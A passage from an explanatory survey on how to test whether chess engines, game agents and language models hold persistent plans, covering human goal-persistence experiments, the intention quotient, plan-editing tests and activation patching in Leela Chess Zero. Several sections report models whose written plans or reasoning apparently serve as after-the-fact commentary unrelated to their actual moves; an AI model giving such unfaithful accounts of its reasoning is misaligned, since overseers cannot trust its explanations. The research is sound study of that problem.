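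Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, ran detour and rival-goal tests on people. In their first experiment, 50 students guided a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The instructions were to arrive in as few steps as possible, and did not mention intentions or commitment. The students also knew that random drift could push the character to a nearby square, with a 10 percent chance at each step.

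In the tenth and last round, the program replaced the random drift with a planned one. As soon as a student first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the character one square in the opposite direction. This left it two steps closer to the other restaurant than to the one the student had moved towards. In a questionnaire afterwards, none of the students reported noticing anything unusual about that round.

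The comparison player was a Markov decision process, an agent that chooses each action by its expected future reward from the current state, so it looks ahead but has no memory. Cheng and colleagues added a little randomness to its choices.

| Situation after the push | People who kept the original goal | Runs in which the memoryless agent kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate push, original goal now farther away | 35 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
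| Random push, original goal now farther away | 12 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| Random push, goals equally distant | 30 of 41 | 26 of 52 |
| Deliberate push in a second experiment, goals equally distant | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Most people stuck with the original goal even when it took extra steps to reach. The memoryless agent never did, and it chose each goal about half the time when the distances were equal. So the history influenced people's choices, but these results alone don't show that they were following a plan. In the first experiment, a player that kept pressing the same arrow key would also head back towards the original restaurant.

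Another of their experiments is harder to explain by repeated key presses. In a game resembling Pac-Man, 20 people collected dots, with two on the screen at any time. When a player reached one dot, the other stayed and a new one appeared elsewhere. People tended to go for the old dot when the two were equally far away. They chose the old dot in 17 percent of rounds when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but chose the new dot in only 4 percent of rounds when it was five steps farther away than the old one. According to the fitted model, an old dot was as attractive as a new one about 0.8 of a step closer (0.47/0.56).

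Cheng and colleagues conclude that people had already settled on the old dot while heading for the previous one. People also started moving towards old dots about 50 milliseconds sooner. Both results are consistent with planning, though players had also had more time to look at the old dot, which alone might have given it a small advantage.

The most distinctive result came from forks where one branch led to a single restaurant and the other kept both within reach, with no difference in distance. When people reached the fork after four steps, they chose the branch that committed them 86 percent of the time. In an online repetition, they chose it 64 percent of the time, and 34 percent when the fork came at the start. The preference disappeared when the researchers moved the restaurants so that both branches kept the options open. A similar test in chess would offer a model two equally good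 moves, one of which permanently rules out the queenside advance. A model committed to a kingside attack might choose that move more often than the same model without the game history.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that this stubbornness may save people the effort of planning again and make them more predictable to others and to their future selves. They note that a simpler rule, choosing a goal at random and sticking to it, would explain why people resumed their original course but not why they preferred the committing branch. Even the simpler rule would count as a persistent plan in a game-playing model, because the model would have to store its choice.

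*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models on a task in which they repeatedly chose which of six potions to brew and tried to discover its recipe. People gradually explored the potions, while most models either kept using one recipe they had found or performed surprisingly badly. Repeating a successful recipe isn't strong evidence of a plan, because each attempt is complete in itself and a preference for known recipes would produce the same choices. Each model also had its own pattern of choices, which varied little between runs, so human results are a poor guide to what any particular model will do.

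### The intention quotient

The swapped-history test looks at one move at a time, but a player can pursue an aim by many routes. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure that covers all of them. For a given outcome, they calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching it that any allowed policy could achieve from the current state. The intention quotient is the position of the agent's own policy between these limits:

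ρ(*s*) = [P_agent(*s*) − P_min(*s*)] / [P_max(*s*) − P_min(*s*)].

A quotient of 1 means the agent does as much as possible to bring the outcome about, and 0 means it does as much as possible to avoid it. The denominator is the scope of agency, which measures how much the agent's choices can affect the outcome. If Black can always keep a knight off f5, the scope is close to zero and we can learn little about White from the quotient. The researchers therefore give more weight to states with a larger scope when averaging over a series of states.

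They tried the method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, too low by their standards to draw a conclusion. They then varied the road surface, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached their threshold of 0.5, so they concluded there was evidence of intentional behaviour.

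The car did tend to hit pedestrians. Cano Córdoba (2025) explains in *Towards Responsible AI* that he and his colleagues programmed it to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it had the opportunity. But the car was also memoryless, as the method assumes every agent to be, so it could score highly without carrying any aim from one moment to the next.

Cano Córdoba also uses the quotient over time to define commitment. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays above a chosen threshold for as long as the outcome is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. In the invented example below, the outcome is a white knight on f5, the quotient must be at least 0.7, and a position doesn't count if the best achievable probability is 0.05 or less.

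| White's move | Lowest probability | White's probability | Highest probability | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

White counts as committed from move 12. It still counts as committed if it gives up the aim at move 15, because Black has covered f5 by then. This sense of commitment is close to Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment.

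The definition has a loophole because it allows the starting point to be the last position in the series. If the knight is on f5 by then, the outcome is certain and that position is exempt, so any game in which the knight gets to f5 counts as commitment. An investigator can close the loophole by fixing the starting move in advance and requiring a minimum number of non-exempt positions.

Even then, a memoryless player that tends to put knights on f5 will pass. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how an agent reconsiders its intentions over time, but their definitions can be extended to agents with memory. An investigator can therefore combine the quotient with swapped histories. Suppose the highest achievable probability of reaching f5 is 0.80 and the lowest is 0. If the model reaches f5 with probability 0.72 after a history that suggests this aim and 0.40 after one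 that suggests another, its quotients are 0.90 and 0.50. The difference of 0.40 is the carry-over on the quotient's scale, which would be zero for a memoryless player.

Exact calculations are practical only in small games or simple endings. In a full game of chess, the investigator would have to estimate the model's probability by playing many games from the position. They would also have to estimate the two limits by building players that seek or avoid f5. Those players won't be perfect, so the estimated limits will be too close together. The answer also depends on the opponent, whose replies the method treats as part of the environment.

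### Why a player always agrees with itself

A model can follow its own rollout closely without having a plan. To produce a rollout, the investigator lets the model play both sides from the current position and records the resulting line. The follow-through rate is the share of those moves that the model then makes in the real game. Treating a high rate as evidence of a plan is circular, because the same model chooses the moves in both the rollout and the game.

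A deterministic memoryless player always plays the same move, *f*(*s*), in position *s*. Its rollout from *s*₀ starts with *f*(*s*₀), which leads to *s*₁, and then *f*(*s*₁), which leads to *s*₂. In the real game, the player also plays *f*(*s*₀) and reaches *s*₁. If the opponent then replies with *f*(*s*₁), the game reaches *s*₂, where the player makes the same move as in the rollout. Its follow-through rate is therefore 100 percent for as long as the opponent's replies match the rollout, although it stores nothing between moves. Even the network of Ruoss and colleagues would match its own rollout perfectly while switching from one forced mate to another, provided that Stockfish wasn't choosing any of its moves.

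A player that samples moves from its policy will match less often, but its score mostly reflects how predictable it is. If it gives each of its five moves in the line a probability of 0.8, it completes the line in about 33 percent of games against an opponent that cooperates. Raising each probability to 0.95 increases this to 77 percent without adding any memory.

For a useful comparison, the investigator needs a copy of the model that receives only the board. The investigator records the original's rollout, then looks for positions along it where the copy usually chooses a different move. If the original keeps to its line in those positions, the board alone can't explain its moves, and the controls for skill, style and recent moves can show whether an earlier aim does.

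## Checking a language model's stated plans against its moves

A language model that reasons in writing may state its aim. Before White's eleventh move, for example, it might write that it will bring its knight to f5 via f1 and g3. The investigator then doesn't have to infer an aim from the moves, but the written plan may play no part in how the model chooses them. The model could pick each move from the position alone and add the plan as commentary.

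The investigator can count how often the model follows its stated plan and compare this with how often it would have made the same moves without the plan. They can also change the written plan and see whether the moves change with it.

### Measuring follow-through

The investigator first turns each written plan into a claim that can be checked against the game, such as "a white knight will reach f5 by move 20". Whoever does this shouldn't see the later moves, because hindsight makes it easy to read a vague sentence as a prediction of whatever happened. The investigator has to leave out plans as vague as "improve my pieces".

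The plan must also be possible to carry out. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) counts a plan as valid only if every action is possible when the agent takes it and the final state meets the goal. The researchers also check each executed action, because an agent can reach its goal after an illegal step. In chess, a program that implements the rules can reject a plan to move a knight from f1 to f5 in one move.

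The follow-through rate is then

F = plans carried out in time / plans that stayed possible.

If Black covers f5 with a pawn, the investigator leaves the plan out of both numbers. If White needlessly trades off the knight, the plan counts as a failure, because otherwise a model that kept ruining its own plans could still score 100 percent. The investigator can separately list cases where a clearly better aim turned up, judged by an engine threshold set in advance.

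Suppose a model states one plan in each of 150 games, all the plans stay possible, and the model carries out 96 of them, or 64 percent. The investigator then pairs each game with a plan from another game that had a similar position, and finds that the moves fulfil 63 of these 150 borrowed plans, or 42 percent. The rate for the model's own plans is 22 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 5.6 points. The kind of position alone can therefore account for about two thirds of the 64 percent.

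The remaining 22 points could still come from the position, because the model had it as input when it wrote each plan. A position that suits a knight on f5 makes the model more likely both to announce the plan and to play the moves. To rule this out, the investigator can sample many plans from the same position and keep the runs in which the model makes the same next move, such as the knight to f1, but has announced different squares after it. If Black's reply is also the same, these runs have the same board and game record and differ only in what the model wrote. If the knight then goes to g3 more often in the runs where the model announced g3 than in those where it announced e3, the written text must have caused the difference.

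### How often agents do what they declared

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether three language models followed their own plans outside board games, in web browsing, software repair and a simulated household. Each model could see its plan but took one action at a time, and nothing forced it to keep to the plan. A program matched the steps of the plan to the model's actions. A run passed only if the actions included every planned step in the declared order, though extra actions in between were allowed.

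| Benchmark | All plans | Shortest plans | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 42–68% | 66–85% | 18–52% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 28–45% | 62–73% | 9–13% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 22–27% | 53–92% | 0–1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12–25% | 33–48% | 6–21% |

Each range in the table runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. Longer plans scored much lower, partly because of how the measure works. An agent that carries out each step with a probability of 0.8 completes 51 percent of three-step plans but only 13 percent of nine-step plans. A run also fails if the agent sensibly revises its plan after finding an empty cupboard. On the other hand, some passes may be routine, since an agent that has to put a mug on a shelf will look for the mug first whether or not it wrote that down.

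### Deleting and replacing the plan

Editing the plan is a more direct test of whether it influences the moves. In an invented example, White has a knight on f1, and a chess engine rates moving it to g3 and moving it to e3 equally. The investigator changes the plan that the model wrote earlier but keeps the position and game record the same.

| Earlier plan in the model's input | Knight to g3 | Knight to e3 | Other moves |
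|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, through g3 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| No plan | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Replacement plan, through e3 | 20% | 65% | 15% |

Here the model relies on the written plan to keep its aim from one move to the next. Deleting the plan removes most of the preference for g3, and replacing it with a different plan reverses the preference. Neutral text gives the same result as no text, so the preference weakens because the plan's content is gone, not because there is less text.

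If replacing the plan changes the moves but deleting it doesn't, the model can follow a written plan but didn't need this one, perhaps because it could work out the same aim again from the board or the game record. If neither edit changes the moves, the plan was only commentary on them.

The investigator should delete every mention of the plan, since the model may have repeated it in later reasoning. They should then run the edited input from the beginning, because the model may store activations from text it has already processed. If the model reasons again before moving, it may write a new plan, and the investigator should record how often the new plan matches the old one.

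Researchers have made similar edits to chess reasoning within a single move. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to estimate the winning chances of several candidate moves and then choose one. The researchers scrambled the order of the written estimates and checked whether the final choice changed. It changed in over 93 percent of positions for the model trained with their method, verifiable process supervision. For a model trained on examples and then by ordinary reinforcement learning, it changed in only 41.5 percent, so that model often played the same move regardless of its written estimates. The edited estimates were all written for the move the model was about to make, so the results don't show whether a plan written three moves earlier would have any effect.

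Without such an edit, it is hard to tell whether a model's stated reasoning led to its move or only comments on it. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, judges score chess models' reasoning for faithfulness, and one example from a model trained by reinforcement learning received 1 out of 10. A judge can notice when the reasoning supports one move and the model plays another. But a model that picked its move first and then wrote a fluent argument for it could still get a high score.

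*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) provides evidence that plans supplied by other people affect agents. The study covers 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four language models and eight variations of the plan. The standard plan helped the agent fix more problems, and periodic reminders reduced departures from it. The agent did worse with a poor plan than with none, which would be hard to explain if it ignored the plan. Without a plan, agents fell back on routines from their training. However, these plans were instructions, and a model might respond differently to an aim it wrote for itself.

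### What a model writes and what it represents

A related weakness of a replacement test is that a model may respond more strongly to a sentence in its input than to the same information inside its network. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, using beliefs about hidden facts such as an opponent's strategy or cards. They tested three language models on simple two-choice games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

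The researchers found a gap between what the models could report and what their activations contained. Probes of the activations were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was guessing the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to read the activations with a cruder method. If the same holds for plans, a model's description of its plan could be wrong even when its network represents one.

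There was a second gap between beliefs and actions. In the two-choice games, the best response to a model's own decoded belief would have earned a higher payoff than the model's actual play in about 95 percent of games. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different belief, the model's choices moved in the expected direction in around 70 percent of trials, against 50 percent by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt affected choices much more strongly but didn't reliably raise payoffs. Following a replacement plan therefore shows how a model treats written text. The investigator still needs the deletion test to find out whether the model was relying on its own plan.

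Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models favoured whichever action was labelled A. They often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, and a much lower one when it was labelled B. An investigator who calls two replacement plans A and B should therefore swap the labels in half of the runs. Newer models may have a smaller gap between their beliefs and their actions. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

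Arghal and colleagues studied the moves and activations of GPT-OSS-20B together, using the agent that walked through grids to a goal square. The agent passed a consistency check like those used on chess engines. Reflecting the grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, swapping its rows with its columns, or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference to its performance.

That result suggests that the agent steadily pursued the goal, but the experiment without a door showed that it was also drawn to keys. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs when the key was present and 75.5 percent when it was absent. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training led the agent to associate keys with progress. A written plan that mentioned only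 the goal would omit part of what guided the agent's moves.

The researchers also tested whether they could predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. They trained a small network on 3,000 runs to predict all ten at once, so that it couldn't use one predicted move to guess the next. This probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time from activations just before the agent began its written reasoning, and 66.5 percent of the time from activations after it. The later activations were also better for predicting sequences of up to four moves.

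For longer sequences, by contrast, the probe did better before the reasoning than after it. Beforehand, it got all of the next five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, all six in 5.0 percent and all seven in 3.8 percent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning shifts the agent's focus from the whole route to the next step. An investigator looking for a long plan might therefore find more of it in the activations from before the agent starts writing.

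The long-range results are weaker than they look, because an agent crossing an open area often keeps going in the same direction. Suppose it repeats its previous move 65 percent of the time (an invented figure). A probe that predicted the first move with 41.5 percent accuracy and then repeated that prediction would get five moves in a row right about 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses. A fair baseline would be a player that tends to walk straight.

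Larger probes didn't consistently do better, which is some evidence that the probe wasn't solving the maze itself. Editing the activations in a single layer had no effect on the agent's moves. Editing all layers at once did change the moves, but only when the edits were made at the text describing the grid or immediately before the action. Arghal and colleagues therefore regard the causal link between these activations and the moves as an open question. They also probed one decision at a time, so even a fully decoded route would be evidence that the agent looks ahead, but not that it keeps its plan until the next decision.

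An agent that keeps to its plan but misreads the board can look as if it has dropped the plan. Another of their probes reconstructed the grid from the agent's activations, often putting the agent or the goal a square or two off. On average, 58 percent of the agent's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed grid, though some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four moves to choose from. It is therefore worth asking a chess model where the pieces are before scoring how well it follows its plan.

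### Chess models that explain their moves

Until recently, language models that could explain their chess moves played too badly for their plans to be of much interest. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a 4-billion-parameter model with an estimated Lichess rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. QUEEN combines a Leela Chess Zero network that reads the board with a language model that writes an analysis in prose, then gives its chosen move and a principal variation.

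QUEEN learned to explain positions through a kind of written search. It analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, and another language model combined the three analyses into an explanation of the original position. QUEEN then trained on that explanation if Stockfish rated the new line higher than QUEEN's old one. Its rating rose by 915 points over seven rounds.

Bhaskar and colleagues checked the explanations in three ways. They estimated QUEEN's rating from 32 games against engines. They had Stockfish look for mistakes in the principal variations, meaning moves that lower the winning chance by at least 10 points, and found none in 68.8 percent of lines from puzzles and 66.6 percent of lines from ordinary positions. Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol graded the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 3.51 for its choice of lines, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's own explanations, but 2.76 for its use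 of chess ideas, against 3.61. (Language models tend to favour their own writing, which is why *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* left one model out of a similar comparison.)

None of these evaluations compares QUEEN's explanations with the moves it later plays. QUEEN could give a line with no mistakes and then choose a different, equally good continuation on its next turn. It receives the current position and some text, so it has no written plan to follow unless the operator includes its earlier explanation in that text. If its later moves still matched its principal variation, the reason could simply be that it usually chooses the same move in the same position.

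The researchers considered whether QUEEN might copy the Leela network's top move and attach an explanation afterwards. They collected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves had winning chances within 3 points of the best. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 percent of them, so it wasn't just copying. It could still be choosing its own move first and then writing an explanation for it.

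A proper test would be fairly easy to run with QUEEN and the 1,000 positions. QUEEN writes its explanation before naming its move, so an investigator can change the explanation and see whether the move changes to match. The positions also suit a test of persistence, because the engine scores don't single out one best move. An investigator could give QUEEN either its own earlier explanation or one that recommends another good line, and count how often it follows each.

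### Plans stored outside the model

Some systems make a plan last by storing it and enforcing it in ordinary software. Oota and colleagues also tried this, using programs that made the agent keep to the structure it had declared. Success rose from 48 to 92 percent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on software repair. However, the method that worked best on the household tasks runs several candidate plans and selects the most promising result, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gain. When software guarantees that the agent follows its plan, the results are not evidence that the model would keep to a plan unaided.

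In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time. A fast model called JEV picks each action from a list of allowed actions. GPT-6 Astra, a slower and more capable language model, writes a plan about once every 60 seconds of game time and after certain events. The plan sets targets, such as the number of bases, and the conditions for starting or ending an attack. Each plan stays in force over many actions, and GPT-6 Astra can see it when writing the next plan.

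JEV reads the plan, and the software also changes JEV's list of available actions to fit it. When the plan calls for saving up for a new base, the software can remove less important purchases from the list until there is enough money. It also sets a minimum time before the army can switch between attacking and retreating. JEV's moves would therefore match parts of the plan even if it ignored the text.

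The combined system won all four of its games against opponents that didn't cheat, including two at the highest such level, and lost one to an opponent that could see more of the map. JEV alone played one full game, against a much weaker opponent, and reached the 20-minute limit without building a second base. Each system also fought 105 small battles. With planning, the average share of enemy units destroyed rose from 16.5 to 37.7 percent, though wins rose only from 3 to 7.

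Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controlled ablation, a comparison that removes only the planner. The action lists and the way the software carried out commands also improved between the two systems. JEV alone was offered the option to build an Immortal, a powerful ground unit, at only three decisions and never chose it. The combined system was offered that option 34 times and chose it 26 times. It was never offered Sentries, a unit that JEV alone chose 17 times. Some of the apparent strategy may therefore come from the action lists rather than the planner.

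An ablation could compare four versions of the system that run the same software but give JEV the written plan, the restricted list, both or neither. If the written plan alone had no effect, the persistence would come from the software. A fifth version could give JEV a plan from another game, to separate the value of this plan from the value of having any plan.

A system can also commit to many moves at once. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Its language model writes Python code that can submit up to 100 moves in one call, along with predictions of what each move will do. According to the detailed description, a wrong prediction doesn't stop the sequence. The software reports the first error and carries on until the level or game ends, or until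 the same move fails twice in a row. (The paper's introduction says instead that a wrong prediction stops it immediately.)

Carrying on regardless resembles Rao and Georgeff's blind commitment, except that the software, not the model, keeps the sequence going. The 100 moves amount to one decision, and counting them separately would give the agent a follow-through rate close to 100 percent whatever the model was like. The useful evidence comes from between calls, when the model can continue or change course. The number of calls also depends on the software's rules. When Banwait added a rule that stopped a sequence if the board repeated an earlier state, the share of single-move calls rose from 8.9 to 17.8 percent.

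The agent keeps written notes of its goal, plan, hypotheses and findings, which remain when the software deletes old text. It rewrote its goal a median of eight times on levels where it got stuck, compared with once on levels it completed. Banwait blames the failures on a misunderstanding of the game, and an agent that has misunderstood a game ought to change its goal, so the rewrites may have been a response to the problem rather than its cause. Stuck levels can also go on much longer, which leaves more time for rewriting. In one game, the agent declared a level unsolvable after 739 actions and then made another 1,240. A better measure would be the number of rewrites per 100 actions, counting separately those that followed new evidence against the old goal.

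The agent's best score on the benchmark's hidden games rose from 6.06 to 10.98 when Banwait added the notes, so they seem to matter a great deal. The higher score doesn't prove that the model plans, because the notes might help it remember the rules it has discovered as much as they help it remember a goal. An investigator would need to test the model with and without the notes, and then edit the stored goal but not the stored findings.

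## Looking for future moves inside a chess network

A chess network that outputs only move probabilities leaves no notes for an investigator to edit. To find out whether it uses future moves to choose the present one, the investigator has to read and alter its activations. Several researchers have done this with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with explicit search. They studied its policy network alone, which takes a position and produces move probabilities in a single pass. (A slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess without search.)

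In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network had learned to look ahead. The network is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token of text, whereas Leela's network keeps one for each of the 64 squares and updates all of them in each of its 15 layers. Information moves between squares through attention heads. Each head gives every pair of squares a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other.

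The network's final step scores a move using only the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers would likewise store information about future moves in the numbers for the squares those moves involve.

The standard network receives the current position and the seven before it. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to use only the current position, so their results apply to a player with no memory of earlier positions.

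### Activation patching step by step

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third half-move of the line. (The paper calls it the third "move".) If the network plays the knight to g6 because of the mate on h4, the numbers it keeps for h4 should affect its choice now, before the rook has gone anywhere. Activation patching tests this in four steps:

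1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the right move.
2. Make a small change to the position that spoils the solution, such as altering what stands on h6. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but in one layer replace the numbers for one square with those saved from the changed position. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
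4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls, then repeat for every other square and layer.

A large fall in the probability of the right move means that the original numbers held something the network needed to find it. Jenner and colleagues measured the fall as a drop in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that probability. If *p* starts at 50 percent, a drop of 1.88 in log odds lowers it to 13 percent, and a drop of 0.55 lowers it to 37 percent.

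The results depend heavily on the change in step 2. For example, a new enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece will land makes the move look bad even to a player that considers only the next capture. Patching would then mostly reveal simple rules. The investigator needs a change that ruins the solution for a reason simple rules don't cover.

### Using a weaker network as a filter

Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker Leela network to help find such changes and to choose the puzzles. The weaker network has only 390,000 parameters, compared with the main network's 109 million.

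They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any in which the weak network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 percent. They then kept only puzzles in which the main network gave each of those moves at least 50 percent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, meaning that the weak network gave it at least 50 percent. Otherwise, the third half-move would depend on the opponent's reply, and the researchers wouldn't know which move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent.

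For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred changed positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those in which the main network's probability for the original solution fell below 10 percent while the weak network's log odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They also rejected changes that clearly improved the solver's position, since the original solution might then lose probability only because a better move had appeared. From the rest, they picked the one that least affected the weak network's move probabilities.

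Jenner (2024), in a post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, says that early results on ordinary puzzles were noisy and often small, and that filtering the puzzles made the results much clearer. The filter selects for whatever the strong network can do and the weak one can't, which could be look-ahead or a larger stock of chess knowledge. It also limits the results to unusual positions. Jenner adds in the comments that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, although he hadn't measured this systematically.

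### What the interventions found

In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at the square the researchers had changed, where the two inputs differed. In the late layers, it had the largest effect at the square where the current move lands, because the network reads the move's score from there. Both results follow from how the network is built.

In the middle layers, patching the landing square of the third half-move had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle, which averaged only 0.55. This comparison is demanding because a large effect at any one of those squares would raise the figure.

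They then looked at how this information reaches the present move. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, mattered more on average than any of the network's other 359. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest weight carried information from the landing square of the third half-move to the landing square of the present move (from h4 to g6 in the example).

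Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. General damage to the network is unlikely to explain the result, because the change affects only one of about 1.5 million attention weights.

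Another experiment tested whether the network works out what the third half-move would achieve. Many of its attention heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. If the third half-move put a rook on h4, for example, the rook would attack along its row and column, so the researchers blocked the information leaving h4 through the rook heads. They left open the link to the square the rook came from so that the network could still represent the rook move itself. In 60 percent of puzzles with lines longer than three half-moves, this blocking reduced the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

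These results come mostly from sacrifices. In 83 percent of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because it captures a piece the solver has offered. The figure for unfiltered puzzles is 47 percent. When the two landing squares differed, all the effects were weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 together. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told the podcaster Filan that the effects were often large where they appeared, but that some puzzles showed none.

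### Reading the third half-move with a probe

The patching results show that h4 matters to the network, but they don't show that the network represents a rook going there. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find the landing square of the third half-move. Let *h*(*y*) be the network's list of numbers for square *y*, and let *a* be the landing square of the present move. The probe gives each square the score

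score(*y*) = *U h*(*y*) · *V h*(*a*),

where *U* and *V* are tables of numbers that the probe learns. (The full version adds a learned constant.) An attention head computes its weights in much the same way, and the researchers modelled the probe on L12H12. They trained it on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it found the right square 92 percent of the time.

A probe might do well because it has learned to solve the puzzles itself. To check this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which passes on information about the board but hasn't learned any chess. That probe was right 15 percent of the time, well above the 1.6 percent expected from picking one of 64 squares at random. So a probe can predict some moves from the board alone, but most of the 92 percent accuracy on the trained network depends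 on what the network has learned.

The control doesn't show that the network stores the answer as a future move. A trained network may represent useful facts, such as which squares a rook can reach and which of them the opponent guards. The probe may then combine these facts into an answer the network never computes. Probing a trained network that can't solve the puzzles would be a stricter control.

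Changing the activations along the probe's learned direction would also help, but Jenner told Filan that this hadn't worked well. Subtracting the direction often damaged the network's play, but so did unrelated changes. He had no result in which adding a direction made the network switch to a move the researchers had picked. The case for look-ahead therefore combines the probe, which clearly concerns future moves, with separate interventions that show which information the network uses.

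### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used the same retrained network to study the fifth and seventh half-moves, which are the solver's third and fourth moves. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which half-moves land on the same square, because the network's behaviour varied greatly with this pattern. The table shows the effect of patching the landing square of the fifth half-move.

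| Third half-move | Opponent's reply | Fifth half-move | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands on A | Captures on A | Lands on C | Strong |
| Lands on A | Lands on B | Lands on C | Moderate |
| Lands on A | Lands on C | Captures on C | Weak |

The effects of patching the third half-move's square followed the same order. L12H12 carried information to the present half-move from both the third and the fifth. Cruz suggests that the network applies similar mechanisms at different depths. Some puzzle types didn't fit his account of L12H12, and others relied on a different head, L12H17, which was more active when the line didn't end in checkmate.

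Cruz concludes that the network considers up to the seventh half-move, but the evidence for the seventh is weak. Patching its square had a small effect, and the probe was only slightly more accurate than one trained on a random network. The results for the opponent's moves are also harder to interpret. In puzzles where all five half-moves landed on different squares, probes could read the opponent's replies, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching a single square doesn't reveal, or it may not use it at all.

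Each of these experiments follows a single line of play. Jenner's post distinguishes this kind of look-ahead from search, which also compares lines. A network could examine one promising line and play a safe move instead if that line turned out badly, without comparing two lines.

To look for a comparison between lines of play, Cruz started with about 4 million puzzles and selected 609 in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and then had a clear continuation for each. Patching the landing square of the third half-move in either line often raised the odds of the other line's first move.

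The result suggests that the network represents a future move in both lines. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. If patching removes some of the support for B, A's probability rises automatically. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group that Cruz plotted.

Jenner described a more direct test to Filan. He and his colleagues took positions in which either of two moves started a winning sequence. When they intervened on one of the moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined. A network that treats either move as enough to win would behave this way, but the researchers tried only a few puzzles and didn't publish the result.

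### Look-ahead or patterns that span several moves

A commenter on Jenner's post offered another explanation for the original results. The network might have learned that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight that guards h4. A network that had learned this pattern would also need information about h4, so patching that square would hurt its play even if it never worked through the moves.

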